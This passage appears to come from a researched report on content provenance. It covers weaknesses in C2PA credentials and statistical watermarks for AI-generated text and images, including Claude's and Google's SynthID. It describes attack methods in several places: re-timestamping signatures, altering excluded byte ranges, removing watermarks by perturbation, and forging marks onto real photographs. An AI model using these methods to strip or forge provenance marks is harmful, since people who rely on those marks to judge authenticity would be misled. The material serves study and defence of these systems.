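UMBC Cyber Defense Lab's *Talk* (2026), a summary that the team published two months before the paper, reports that the camera and the validator agree strongly on the assertions but not on the timestamp. It also says that C2PA achieves its limited goal of making assertions tamper-evident, whereas the paper says that it fails even at this. The difference seems to depend on whether the signing key is secret. An attacker can't change an assertion unnoticed without the key, but one who has stolen it can write new assertions, compute a new hash and sign the result, and the forgery looks exactly like an original. Revocation is the defence against stolen keys, and C2PA does not require validators to check for it. C2PA therefore fails on all five goals, but it fails on claim integrity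 only if the key is compromised. As long as the key is safe, a reader whose validator accepts the Courier's photograph still has good evidence that nobody altered the assertions.

### Timestamps and revocation

The timestamp attack needs no stolen key. Let σ be the camera's signature on the claim and H a hash function. The timestamp authority A returns a token

τ = Sign_A(H(σ), t),

where t is the current time. The token covers the signature, but the signature contains nothing about the token. An attacker can delete τ, send H(σ) to an authority again, and attach the new token τ′ with its later time t′. Both tokens are valid for the same signature. Golaszewski and colleagues altered the timestamp of a test image, and validators displayed the altered date with no warning that it might not be the original one.

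An honest authority stamps only the current time, so a replacement timestamp from it can make a signature look newer but never older. That would help somebody pass off an old flood photograph as this week's if the record contained no capture date. To prevent this, the team proposes putting the evidence about time in a timestamped assertion that the signature covers.

C2PA made revocation checks optional out of concern for privacy. When a validator does check, the specification permits only the Online Certificate Status Protocol, in which the validator asks the issuer's server about a particular certificate. The issuer can then see which certificate somebody is examining, and when. A journalist investigating a leaked photograph might well object to that. C2PA forbids an older method, the certificate revocation list, in which the validator downloads the whole list and looks up the certificate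 itself, so the issuer learns much less. Golaszewski and colleagues consider the ban a mistake even on privacy grounds, and it is hard to see the case for it.

Many users already give up more privacy than this when they upload a file to a web service to verify it. The same analysis in McCollum (2026), *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems*, reports that these services receive the whole file, its provenance data, the user's IP address and the time of the check. Even when the user's own browser does the checking, it contacts a server every minute during the session.

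C2PA instead recommends that the device check the certificate's status when it signs and store the result in the record. This avoids the later lookup, but the result shows only that the issuer had not revoked the certificate by the time of signing. Nikon's certificates were still valid when Horshack made his forgeries, so a stored result would have supported the forgeries.

A validator should not reject everything that a revoked key ever signed. Jia and colleagues point out that a revoked key may indicate a later compromise without invalidating every earlier file. If a thief stole a camera's key in June, the camera's pictures from May are as trustworthy as before. To apply this rule, a validator has to rely on timestamps to tell which signatures came before the theft. An attacker could discredit an honest picture from May by giving it a new timestamp from July, which would lead a strict validator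 to reject it. Dates would not have helped in Nikon's case, because the flaw was there from the start.

The German technology site Heise compared the situation with the padlock in a web browser. A website's certificate needs regular renewal and its issuer can revoke it, but Heise's *Photo news* observed that C2PA probably had no plan for a global recall. C2PA makes the same comparison in its own defence, since browsers have used the same type of certificate for decades. That is true, but a certificate system also needs a way to tell the people who rely on it when a certificate can no longer be trusted.

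### Bytes outside the hash

A hash can't cover the bytes that will contain it, so software has to leave at least the embedded record out of the calculation. C2PA also allows devices to exclude other parts of a file to protect privacy. A witness may want to remove the location from a photograph before publishing it, and if the hash covered the location, removing it would break the credential.

Google's Pixel 10 Pro put its GPS data in such an excluded range. Golaszewski and colleagues took a photograph with the phone, changed the location in the file and submitted it to ProofMode Verify, a conforming validator, which displayed the false location without detecting the change. Excluding the location from the hash so that people can delete it also allows them to replace it. The team suggests an additional signature for redactions, so that whoever removes something takes responsibility for it.

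If the neighbourhood group's agent read the location of the Courier's photograph from an excluded range, the picture could be of any dam.

The C2PA specification defines a hard binding as hashes that identify "either the entire asset or a portion thereof". C2PA's 2025 white paper overstates this by saying that hard bindings ensure that "any changes to the asset will invalidate the Manifest", so people who have read only the white paper will expect a stronger guarantee than they have.

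The excluded parts can include visible content as well as background data like a location. The security researcher David Buchanan used them to produce a picture of the winning EuroMillions numbers for 28 August 2026 with a trusted timestamp from hours before the draw. Buchanan says in *How to Hack Time, With C2PA* (2026) that anyone can see the image is photoshopped, but its credential passes. The timestamp authority worked correctly. It confirmed that a hash existed before the draw, but the hash did not cover everything visible in the finished picture. Together with the replacement attack, this means an attacker can make a picture's timestamp misleading in either direction.

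### Validators and certified products

Golaszewski and colleagues gave the same images to several widely used validators, and some labelled an image valid that others labelled invalid. The tools also disagreed on whether AI had generated the content. The researchers attribute the contradictions partly to missing information, such as which version of the specification was used for a record, and partly to rules that leave validators too much freedom.

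One of those rules lets a validator ignore any part of a record that comes from a version it does not support and process the rest as though that part were absent. Without this rule, every new version would break older validators. In the specification, C2PA also tells developers to indicate when their software has understood only part of a record. But two validators can both follow the rules and still base their results on different parts of the same record, and a user who consults only one cannot tell that this has happened.

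C2PA's Conformance Program publishes a list of approved cameras, editing programs and validators. C2PA says the programme gives assurance that these products follow the specification and meet security requirements, and that it "guarantees interoperability". Golaszewski and colleagues found that certification rests largely on what companies report about their own products, that nobody examines the products' functions or source code, and that there are no defined security requirements for validators. Some of the validators that gave contradictory results were on the approved list, which is direct evidence against the interoperability claim.

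C2PA sets levels of security requirements for cameras and other products that create credentials. A product's level appears in its signing certificate, so that anyone relying on a credential can take it into account. Google's Pixel Camera app reached Assurance Level 2, the highest that C2PA currently defines. In August 2026, *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) presented an AI-generated image with a valid credential from that app. The credential identified the image as an unedited photograph. Buchanan also uploaded a video that YouTube labelled "captured with a camera", though no camera had captured it.

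The app relies on Android's security features to confirm that nobody has tampered with it. Someone who takes full control of the phone's operating system can defeat those features, and Buchanan reports that working tools for this were in circulation even for fully updated Pixels. He argues that Google cannot realistically fix this, because some of the weaknesses are in the hardware of phones people already own. The app has the top rating, yet it failed in the same way as Nikon's product: the phone used a genuine key to put a correct signature on a picture that did not come from its sensor.

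### Credentials that stop working

Golaszewski and colleagues say signed media sometimes becomes unverifiable within months, in part because certificates expire. According to the specification, however, the record of a photograph "would remain valid indefinitely". An image from a pilot project of the Arizona Secretary of State, who oversees the state's elections, passed validation in January 2025. A year later it failed in both the Content Authenticity Initiative's validator and Adobe's, although nobody had changed the file. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

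Under C2PA, a signed record can stay valid indefinitely only if it has a trusted timestamp. Without one, it becomes invalid when the signing certificate expires. The owner can add a timestamp later, but only before then. An archive that receives a batch of signed photographs without timestamps therefore has a deadline for adding them, which it may not know about.

Changes to the trust list raise the same difficulty. C2PA froze its interim list on 1 January 2026 in favour of an official one. C2PA says content signed while an interim certificate was valid will always count as valid under the older rules, but a validator can apply that policy only with reliable evidence of when the content was signed.

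Someone who opens the Arizona file today may see the same "invalid" result whether a certificate has expired or the file was forged.

### What C2PA has answered and changed

C2PA's white paper of September 2025 predates the analysis by Golaszewski and colleagues but addresses several of the same criticisms. It generally treats the specification and the products as separate matters. It says that a validator that implements the specification badly will give bad results, and that the Conformance Program, which permits third-party testing, exists to deal with that. This is a reasonable answer to some of the contradictory results, but not to the findings on timestamps, revocation and excluded bytes, where an attack can succeed even when products follow the rules exactly. The paper adds that C2PA had not itself requested any independent review of its specifications, though it lists two public ones,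 from NIST and from the NSA with partner agencies.

The first Pixel 10 software left important camera metadata out of the signed record. Google has since adopted some of the team's suggestions, and version 2.3 of the specification also included some. Under version 2.3, a device can declare which version of the specification it followed when it wrote a record, and editing software can declare which trust list it used to check an ingredient. These declarations should make contradictory results easier to explain, but both are optional. Version 2.3 also extended excluded ranges to another way of hashing files, the opposite of what the critics wanted. Golaszewski and colleagues say that version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their concerns.

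They advise against relying on C2PA for financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence until C2PA fixes these problems. Their demonstrations prove that the attacks work, but don't measure how often anyone uses them, and probably nobody is interested in attacking most signed photographs. But somebody may have a strong motive to cheat in the uses they list. Their advice is sound for anyone who would treat a valid credential as sufficient by itself, but too strict for a picture editor who treats it as one more piece of evidence, and also telephones the photographer and compares the scene with other images.

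### Honest mistakes

A signed record can also be wrong when nobody has cheated. In 2025 a photographer borrowed a Leica M11-P, a camera that signs its pictures, from a shop in Sydney. His photograph of a shopping mall has a signed record with the wrong capture date because he had not set the camera's clock. The record also gives an impossible focal length of zero and lists a lens adapter that he is fairly sure he wasn't using. The signature is still valid because the camera did record these values.

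An expert would notice a focal length of zero, but few people would question a plausible date. A trusted timestamp would reveal only some clock errors. If the camera's clock ran a week fast, the claimed capture time would be later than the timestamp, and an attentive reader could see that something was wrong. If it ran a week slow, the record would look like that of a picture taken a week before it was signed.

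The same file shows that a signature can support a fact only indirectly. A second person edited the picture in Adobe's Lightroom, which added his name to the record. Adobe got the name from LinkedIn, which got it from Clear, an identity-checking company that had examined photographs of his passport. In the notation of the earlier logic, this is Adobe quoting LinkedIn quoting Clear. The chain is better evidence than a name typed into a box, but any of the three companies could be mistaken, and the signature shows only what Adobe's software reported.

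Software developers also have to decide which edits the record will list. For another picture, the same editor used two AI tools in Lightroom to select the sky and a building so that he could adjust them separately. The record lists colour or exposure changes, cropping and drawing, but not the use of AI. Omitting it is defensible, because he could have made the selections by hand and the tools generated no new content. Still, anyone who concluded from the record that the editor had used no AI would be wrong.

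Mistakes can also make a truthful record fail validation. In September 2025, a ChatGPT-generated image of a turtle carried a credential that correctly identified it as AI output, but the credential failed validation. Credentials on early Pixel 10 photographs also failed until Google corrected the fault. Anyone who read these failures as signs of forgery would have doubted an accurate label and real photographs.

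## Watermarks in generated text and images

Neither a screenshot of the Courier's photograph nor a paragraph copied from a chat window carries a Content Credential, so AI companies also mark the content itself. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies that serve the EU market to mark what their models generate. These marks give statistical evidence, and people can misread both positive and negative results.

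### The favoured-word test

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposes the text watermark that is easiest to analyse. A language model writes one token at a time, giving every token in its vocabulary a probability at each position. Before picking a token, the model's software hashes the previous one, uses the result to split the vocabulary at random into favoured tokens and the rest, and raises the probability of the favoured ones. The split changes at every position, so readers see no preference for particular words.

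In one of their test settings, the software multiplies the probability of each favoured token by e² ≈ 7.4, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. If "grey" and "overcast" each had a 50% probability and only "grey" is favoured, its probability rises to 88%. But a word that had a 99.9% probability and is not favoured keeps a probability of about 99.3% or more, so the watermark appears mainly where the model had several likely words to choose from.

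The detector needs the splitting rule but not the model. It recreates the split at each position and counts the favoured tokens. Let T be the number of tokens, γ the favoured share of the vocabulary and g the count. Text from a writer who doesn't know the rule should contain γT favoured tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1 − γ)), so the score is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

Suppose a text has 200 tokens, γ is 0.5 and the detector counts 128 favoured tokens. Without a watermark, the expected count is 100 and the standard deviation is √50 ≈ 7.07, so z = 28 / 7.07 ≈ 3.96. The one-sided p-value, which is the chance of a score at least this high under a normal distribution, is about 0.00004, or 1 in 27,000.

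Kirchenbauer and colleagues set their detection threshold at z = 4, which corresponds to a false positive rate of 0.00003. A 200-token text needs at least 129 favoured tokens to exceed it. The watermarked texts averaged 159.5, and the detector caught 98.4% of roughly 500 of them. Most of the misses were texts where the model had little choice of words, typically passages it had memorised.

The calculation treats the tokens as independent coin tosses, but they are not quite independent. If "Obama" is favoured after "Barack", it is favoured every time, so a human article that repeats the name often could score high. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated phrase only once. The normal curve is also an approximation. For 128 out of 200, the exact binomial probability is nearer 0.00005 than 0.00004. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language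 Models* (2023) argues that the z-test gives p-values that are too low at these settings, and *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also warns of more false positives than the formula predicts. Anyone planning to accuse somebody based on "1 in 27,000" should first measure the false-positive rate on text known to be unmarked.

### What the p-value leaves out

A p-value of 0.00004 means that a writer who did not know the rule would have a 0.004% chance of producing text that scores this high. That figure is not the chance that a human wrote the text. The chance that this text is unmarked also depends on how common marked texts are, as with Jia and colleagues' detector of synthetic images.

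Suppose someone tests a million texts at the z = 4 threshold and only ten of them are watermarked. The detector flags those ten and about 30 unmarked texts, so about three in four flags are wrong. If the million texts were all letters from the 1950s, none would be watermarked, so all of the roughly 30 flags would be wrong, even though each would have a p-value below 0.00004.

The hypothesis under test is that the text came from a source without knowledge of the watermarking rule, not that a human wrote it. Such sources include every AI model that uses a different key or none, so a low score cannot show whether a person or another company's model wrote the text. A high score can mean that the marked model wrote the text, that it edited the text, or that a person quoted the model at length.

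Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, expect people to misinterpret probabilistic evidence. In their example, a professor hears that there is a 68% likelihood that an essay contains synthetic content and concludes with too much confidence that the student cheated. They think a court could handle such evidence, because experts can dispute it there and a judge supervises its use, but most institutions that want to catch plagiarism have no comparable procedure.

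### When the detector finds nothing

Suppose AI models wrote 500 of 1,000 texts, and half of those 500 came from a model that watermarks its output. A detector that finds 80% of the watermarks and has a negligible false positive rate flags 200 texts. The other 800 consist of 500 human texts, 250 from models that don't watermark, and 50 whose watermark the detector missed. So AI models wrote 300 of the 800 texts with no detected watermark, or 37.5%.

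More generally, if a is the share of texts that are AI-made, c the share of those that carry a mark, and d the detection rate, then the AI-made share of the unflagged texts is

a(1 − cd) / (1 − acd).

A negative result lowers the probability that the item is AI-generated from 50% to 37.5%. A detector that found every mark would lower it only to 33%, because some models don't mark their output. If every model marked its output and the detector still found 80% of marks, the probability would fall to 17%. The reader of a "no watermark found" message usually knows neither c nor d.

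Universal watermarking is unlikely because anyone can download an open model and run it without a watermark. *Rethinking Visual Provenance* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that verifiers should be able to abstain when the evidence fits several possible histories of the content.

### SynthID-Text

Google's text watermark uses the same idea but avoids pushing the model towards particular words. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, call their method tournament sampling. For each new token, it works as follows:

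1. The software hashes the last four tokens together with a secret key to get a random seed.
2. The seed sets up several scoring functions, each of which gives every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1.
3. The software draws candidates from the model's own probabilities, eight of them if there are three rounds. Some may be the same word.
4. It pairs the candidates at random. In the first round, the candidate with the higher score on the first function wins, and ties are settled at random. The second round uses the second function, and so on.
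5. The last candidate left becomes the next token.

Averaged over all possible seeds, each token wins exactly as often as the model would have chosen it without the watermark. To someone without the key, the choices look like ordinary random ones. Someone with the key can recompute the scores and average them, which should give about one half for unmarked text and more for marked text. The researchers usually ran 30 rounds, so a text of 200 tokens provides 6,000 scores. If these behaved like independent coin tosses, the average for unmarked text would rarely differ from one half by more than 0.02.

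If the model is certain of the next word, all the candidates in the tournament are the same, so choosing among them adds no watermark signal. Short texts also carry little signal because they contain few word choices. Dathathri and colleagues therefore let the detector abstain when it is uncertain, which keeps error rates low on the remaining cases.

Their largest experiment compared watermarked and unwatermarked responses from Google's Gemini, about 20 million in total. The thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01 percentage points and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02, and neither difference was statistically significant. This is strong evidence that the watermark does not make answers worse, but the experiment did not measure how often the detector is wrong.

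The false positive rate depends partly on the detector. Besides the plain average, the Google team proposed a classifier trained on marked and unmarked text. *TextSeal* (2026), which presents a rival watermark, uses a z-score instead of this classifier, on the grounds that a false positive can amount to a wrongful accusation. A classifier's error rate may change on writing unlike its training texts, whereas one can calculate a z-score's error rate in advance and then check it.

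### Claude's watermark

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude models would mark their text with a version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that someone with the key can use it only to estimate how likely it is that Claude partly wrote a text. They can't use it to confirm that a human wrote the text or to tell whether another company's model did. The mark also contains no information about the user.

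Anthropic gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work, the "Principia…". Only "Mathematica" can follow, so that word cannot carry any of the watermark. Factual passages therefore carry a weaker watermark than stories, and code carries a weaker one still, except in its comments.

The same reasoning applies when Claude proofreads. It returns the whole text but copies most of the words from the person's draft, so it chooses only the corrections. Whether these add up to a detectable mark depends on their number and the length of the text, as the favoured-word test can illustrate. Suppose Claude chose 15% of the tokens, 80% of those are favoured, and half of the copied tokens are favoured by chance. In a 200-token note, z is about 1.3, which is unremarkable. In a 2,000-token report with the same proportion of changes, z is about 4.0, which is enough for a flag. Claude's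 detector calculates its score differently, but length should have a similar effect.

A person can therefore write a long report, ask Claude to polish it, and end up with a text that carries the mark. When the watermark was announced, Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) pointed out that press officers who use Claude to clean up or translate their own drafts could stamp them as AI. Anthropic acknowledges that the mark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited. From its account, one would expect results like these:

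| What happened | Likely result of a check with Anthropic's key |
|---|---|
| Claude wrote a long essay | Mark found |
| Claude translated an essay that a person wrote | Mark found, because Claude chose every word |
| Claude rephrased much of a person's long draft | Mark probably found |
| Claude corrected the commas in a person's draft | No mark found |
| Claude wrote a one-line answer | No mark found |
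| Claude wrote an essay and a person replaced every word | No mark found |
| Another company's model wrote the essay | No mark found, even if that model has its own watermark |

Someone who treats the result as a test of authorship would get the translated essay wrong, and also the last three rows.

A mark can be missing for technical reasons too. Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the models that support watermarking and warns that text from one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, may not reliably carry the mark if a developer has changed certain settings, such as temperature.

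### Who can run the detector

As of December 2026, the public cannot check a text for Claude's mark. Anthropic offers detection as a private preview to organisations such as regulators, police forces, news media, fact-checkers, researchers and schools, and to companies that must check their own Claude output. The help page gives no error rates. Anthropic's free public checker reads only the signed credentials on files. *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) describes how closely AI laboratories guard their detectors and keys. Google, by contrast, offers a SynthID detector that anyone can use, and OpenAI has launched a public tool that looks for Content Credentials, SynthID and other marks.

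If a detector is open, someone who wants to remove a mark can keep altering the content and testing it until the detector no longer finds the mark. Releasing the key would be worse. Susser and colleagues point out that in most current schemes the same key creates and detects the mark, so anyone who holds it can put a valid mark on their own text. A company can keep the key private by running the detector on its own servers, but then outsiders have to trust its results.

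Secrecy also makes other people's claims about the mark impossible to check. Within days of Anthropic's announcement, developers were offering tools to remove the mark, including one project with more than 4,500 stars (bookmarks) on GitHub. SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026) reports that nobody could verify that the tools worked, because Anthropic had not released its detection method. Many of them strip metadata or hidden characters, but Claude's text mark uses neither. One developer admitted that his tool's text-rewriting feature did not work yet.

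### Marks in images

Image watermarks come in two main kinds. For a post-hoc watermark, one neural network adds a faint pattern to the finished picture and another checks for it. Google uses a watermark of this kind, SynthID-Image, for all its AI-generated imagery. The other kind is added at the start of generation. Many image models refine random noise step by step into a picture, so the software can use a secret key to choose the noise. The detector runs the process backwards to estimate the noise, then tests the estimate against the key.

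*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google had watermarked more than ten billion images and video frames by late 2025. The researchers expect detectors to eventually check most of the content people share on the web. In their experiments with a version for partner companies, they set the false positive rate at 0.1%. At that rate, a platform that checked a billion unmarked pictures would wrongly flag a million.

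Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, found that Google's detector labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, though the people who posted them said they were not. Google updated the tool after the investigation. False positives would explain these results, but so might AI edits that the people posting didn't know about. The phrase "made or edited" covers both a wholly invented scene and a retouched photograph, much as Claude's mark covers both writing and editing. Gao and colleagues give a similar example of an animation that still carries the mark of one AI-generated texture, although people made most of the rest.

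### Removing a mark

Everyday edits remove few of the better watermarks. *Low-Compute Watermark Removal via Dual-Domain Natural Projection* (2025) reports that, in tests, strong JPEG compression and heavy blurring never removed Tree-Ring, an early watermark embedded in the noise from which an image is generated. Cropping removed it from 27% of images and a 75-degree rotation from 50%, but both visibly damage the picture.

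Deliberate attacks are much more effective. In *MarkNull*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested one on nine watermarks, with 100 images for each. The attacker had a freely available image model, but could not use the detector and did not know the key or even which watermark was present. Eight of the watermarks carry a message in bits. The decoders read 99.8% of the bits correctly before the attack and 53.1% afterwards; guessing would give 50%. The ninth, Tree-Ring, carries no message, and its detection rate fell from 100% to 43%. A faster version of the attack takes half a second per image and is somewhat less effective.

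The average of 53.1% makes the attack look slightly stronger than it was. For two of the watermarks, accuracy fell to about 42%, which is worse than guessing, so an owner who noticed could flip every bit and be right 58% of the time. Cao and colleagues make the same point about rival attacks on video. With those bits flipped, the average is about 57%. Even 60% accuracy can be enough to detect a long message, since 60% of 256 bits gives z = 3.2 by the formula above. But a mark that weak could not support a confident accusation.

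The same researchers also tested attacks on SynthID-Image, using 20 pictures from Google's Imagen 3. They checked for the watermark by asking Gemini, which is an indirect way to consult the detector. One older attack failed on all 20 pictures, while eight others, including both versions of the new one, succeeded on all 20. With so few pictures, the true success rate of any one of those eight could be as low as 86%, though even that would be little reassurance to the watermark's owner. Google's team had already written that perfect security is impossible and that it aimed to make the main attacks difficult and expensive.

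### The impossibility theorem

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, proved that some of this weakness is unavoidable. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without making the output significantly worse. A weak watermark resists only a specified set of changes. Their theorem rules out strong watermarks under two assumptions:

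1. **A quality oracle.** The attacker can judge how good an output is as a response to the prompt, at least up to the quality of the marked model.
2. **A perturbation oracle.** The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and a long series of such changes can lead from one good output to practically any other.

The proof relies on the watermark's low false positive rate. If the detector rarely flags unmarked content, marked outputs can be only a small fraction of all possible good outputs. The attacker starts from a marked output, makes small changes and keeps those that don't reduce its quality. After enough steps, the result is close to a random pick from the good outputs, so it is almost certainly unmarked. The attacker needs neither the key nor any knowledge of the scheme.

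In a trial on three text watermarks, altering the texts lowered the average z-scores from 6.2, 8.2 and 3.5 to 1.6, 1.5 and 0.7. GPT-4 rated the altered texts between −0.07 and −0.09 on a scale from −1 to +1, where negative values favour the original, so the loss of quality was small.

The first assumption is hard to dispute, since a model that can write a good essay can usually also grade one, and it is more likely to hold as models improve. The second is more open to challenge, because when only a few outputs are acceptable, as with a short proof or a fixed legal formula, small changes may not produce another acceptable one. But a watermark is also hard to embed in such cases, because it too depends on having many acceptable outputs to choose from.

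Under the theorem, an attack that removes the watermark preserves the output's quality but not necessarily its meaning. A student who needs any good essay can end up with a different one that would get the same grade, but someone who wants to keep a particular text almost word for word has no such guarantee. For the favoured-word scheme, Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate that an attacker who knows the rule and changes 200 of 1,000 tokens can make at most 400 of them unfavoured. If the other 600 remain favoured, z is still 6.3. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues deny only that a watermark can stop a determined attacker. They accept that weak watermarks have uses, such as keeping AI output out of training data, making cheating less convenient and tracing exact copies.

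### Forging a mark

An attacker can also add a watermark to content that the watermarked model never produced. *Forging Tree-Ring* (2026) notes that removal causes false negatives and forgery causes false positives, and that results on robustness do not show whether a watermark resists forgery. Anyone who concludes from a watermark that a particular model made the content is relying on resistance to forgery, which developers have tested much less.

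A watermark that is hard to remove can make forgery easier. If someone alters a marked image until it shows something else, the watermark may survive and still identify the model as the source.

Elsahar, Lacatusu and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models*, forged several post-hoc watermarks, each from a single marked image, without knowing how the watermark worked. *WMCopier* (2025) reports successful forgeries against closed commercial systems, including Amazon's. A forger could blame a company for pictures its model never made, or put an AI mark on the Courier's photograph of the dam so that a detector reports a real picture as AI-generated. The second is a reversal attack, which makes real content appear AI-made or AI-made content appear real. If the photograph also carried a valid credential from the camera, the credential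 and the watermark would contradict each other.

*Reject and Report* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how often forgeries pass when the watermark is in the starting noise. The forger has one marked image and a copy of the owner's image model, but does not have the key and cannot query the detector. Anyone with such a model can estimate the noise behind a picture, so the forger can reuse the marked image's noise in other content. SemBind, the best earlier defence, accepted up to 55.0% of forgeries that put the mark on an existing picture and up to 46.2% of those that generated a new one.

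Their own scheme, Tripwire-WM, hides a short description of the picture in a part of the noise that the watermark does not use. A forger who copies the noise also copies the description, which does not match the new picture. The scheme accepted none of the first kind of forgery and at most 1.8% of the second, while still accepting at least 99% of genuine images. Its detector labels each image watermarked, unwatermarked, forged, or, if the image is too heavily processed to check, unverified. An owner who sees "forged" learns that somebody is attacking the watermark, which they could not learn from a plain "no watermark" result.

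These are laboratory results, and they depend on keeping both the key and the network that generates the descriptions secret. Wang and colleagues concede that the network's secrecy, unlike the key's, has no mathematical guarantee. The method also applies only to watermarks in the starting noise, so it would not protect watermarks added after an image is generated, such as SynthID-Image.

### Counting instead of accusing

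Susser and colleagues accept most of these criticisms but think they address the wrong use of watermarks. They compare watermarks to wastewater testing, which shows epidemiologists how widespread a disease is in a town without diagnosing anyone. In the same way, a university could estimate how much of its students' work is AI-generated and change its assignments, without accusing any individual. Although a single mark is easy to remove, removing enough to distort the total is much harder. They add that even a removable mark creates friction, because removing it takes effort.

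The arithmetic supports them. If a detector finds a share d of marked texts and wrongly flags a share f of the others, and it flags a share r overall, then the true share of marked texts is

(r − f) / (d − f).

Suppose a watermark detector finds 80% of marked posts, wrongly flags 1% of the rest, and flags 8.9% of a million posts. The marked share is then (0.089 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), or 10%. About one flag in ten is false, which is far too many to justify accusing individual posters, but the estimate of the marked share is still accurate.

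The estimate is accurate only if the value of d is. Susser and colleagues regard watermarks as largely calibrated by construction, because the same scheme controls both marking and detection. That holds for unedited model output, but people edit and shorten what they post. If the detector finds only 40% of marked posts, the same 8.9% means that about 20% of posts are marked, twice the first estimate. Changes over time are more reliable than the level, as long as editing habits stay the same. The estimate also leaves out the output of models that do not mark it, so the total amount of AI-generated content may be much higher.

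## When credentials and watermarks disagree

A picture made with ChatGPT has two marks of its origin, a Content Credential attached to the file and a SynthID watermark in the pixels. OpenAI has used credentials since 2024 and added the watermark in May 2026. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the credential holds more detail, but the watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot or an upload.

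The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, requires both metadata and a watermark on images, audio and video. Plain text needs only a watermark because it cannot carry metadata. The Commission says about 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July 2026.

The credential check and the watermark check don't use each other's results, so both can pass on the same file even when they imply different histories.

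### One image with two histories

Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, produced such files on purpose. They generated 500 pictures with Stable Diffusion XL, a freely available image model, and added Pixel Seal, a Meta watermark that carries a 256-bit message. They then signed copies of every picture with two different manifests, without having to break or steal a key. The honest manifest listed the picture as created by Stable Diffusion and gave its source as a trained AI model. The misleading one left out the source and listed a single action, "edited", in a program called PhotoEditor.

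The researchers submitted one picture to the Content Authenticity Initiative's public Verify site in three versions. For the version without a manifest, the site reported no credential. With the honest manifest, it identified the picture as AI-generated and named the model. With the misleading manifest, it presented the picture as human-edited and did not mention AI. The only warning on the two signed versions was about the certificate, which the site did not recognise because the researchers had issued it to themselves. All three versions contained the watermark, but the site does not check for watermarks.

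Nemecek and colleagues say that the C2PA specification permits this omission. C2PA's implementation guidance is stricter and requires every standard manifest to record whether the software created the asset or opened an existing one, and to give the source type if the software created content. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Writing assertions and actions* likewise requires "opened" or "created" as the first action. By these rules a manifest that lists only "edited" is incomplete, though the Verify site reported no problem. Enforcing the rules would not help much, because a forger could put "opened" first and still leave out where the picture came from.

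The researchers acknowledge that they used only one watermarking method, a self-signed certificate and still images, and that they tested one public validator but no social media platform. They expect that a trusted certificate would remove the warning but not the contradiction. They also say the same contradiction could arise in ordinary work, when someone opens a watermarked AI picture in Photoshop, edits it lightly and exports it with a valid credential. That is plausible, but they did not test it. Their own script wrote the misleading manifest, whereas a commercial editing program follows its own rules about which actions to record.

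### Comparing the two results

Nemecek and colleagues propose running both checks and comparing the results.

| Valid manifest | AI watermark | What the comparison reports |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not found | No evidence either way |
| None | Found | Watermark evidence only |
| Present | Not found | Manifest evidence only |
| Present, discloses AI | Found | Both agree that the picture is AI-made |
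| Present, does not disclose AI | Found | Contradiction, which they call an "authenticated fake" |

The researchers counted a watermark as found if the detector read more than 75% of its 256 bits correctly. On average, the detector read 50.2% of the bits correctly on unmarked pictures, about what guessing would give, and 99.9% on marked ones. If the bits behave like coin tosses, an unmarked picture would pass the threshold less than once in a quadrillion times. To imitate ordinary handling, the researchers also compressed the marked pictures, cropped and resized them, or simulated a screenshot, and then signed them with the misleading manifest. The worst result was still 90.2%. The comparison classified all 3,500 test files correctly, including 2,000 with a contradiction.

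The test conditions made a perfect score easier to get. The comparison relied on a field that the researchers had filled in or left out themselves, and on a watermark that survived everything they did to it. The test files also included no real photographs, so the trial did not measure how often the method would wrongly flag an honest photographer's work.

The comparison could wrongly flag two kinds of real picture as fake. It counts only the source type for wholly AI-generated media as disclosure, but IPTC's vocabulary has a separate value for pictures edited with AI, so a program that applied the rule literally would report an honestly labelled edit as a fake. If someone forged an AI watermark onto the Courier's photograph and re-signed the file in an ordinary editing program, the comparison would also report an "authenticated fake". A contradiction between credentials and watermark is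 a good reason to investigate, but it does not show which to believe.

The comparison also fails if the attacker removes the watermark first. Nemecek and colleagues say that the watermark's absence can be observed, but a genuine signed photograph has no AI watermark either. They concede that a misleading manifest on a picture that has lost its watermark is arguably more dangerous than the contradiction they studied, because a comparison can't detect it.

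They also suggest that editing software should look for existing watermarks before it signs a file. The software would need access to many companies' detectors. The code of practice requires signatories to make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027, for example by putting a publicly readable marker in the content to show which detector to use.

Some companies already offer tools that check for both credentials and watermarks. Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* (2026) announced that its Gemini app would check for Content Credentials as well as SynthID watermarks, but did not explain what users see when the results conflict. OpenAI's public tool looks only for OpenAI's own credentials and watermarks, so it does not look for a contradictory credential from another company's software.

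### Sixty combinations

Microsoft's experts suggest linking the marks. In the design that Young and colleagues analysed, the watermark's identifier and the file's soft hash both lead to a copy of the manifest in the provider's database. If someone strips the manifest from the file, a validator can still retrieve the copy.

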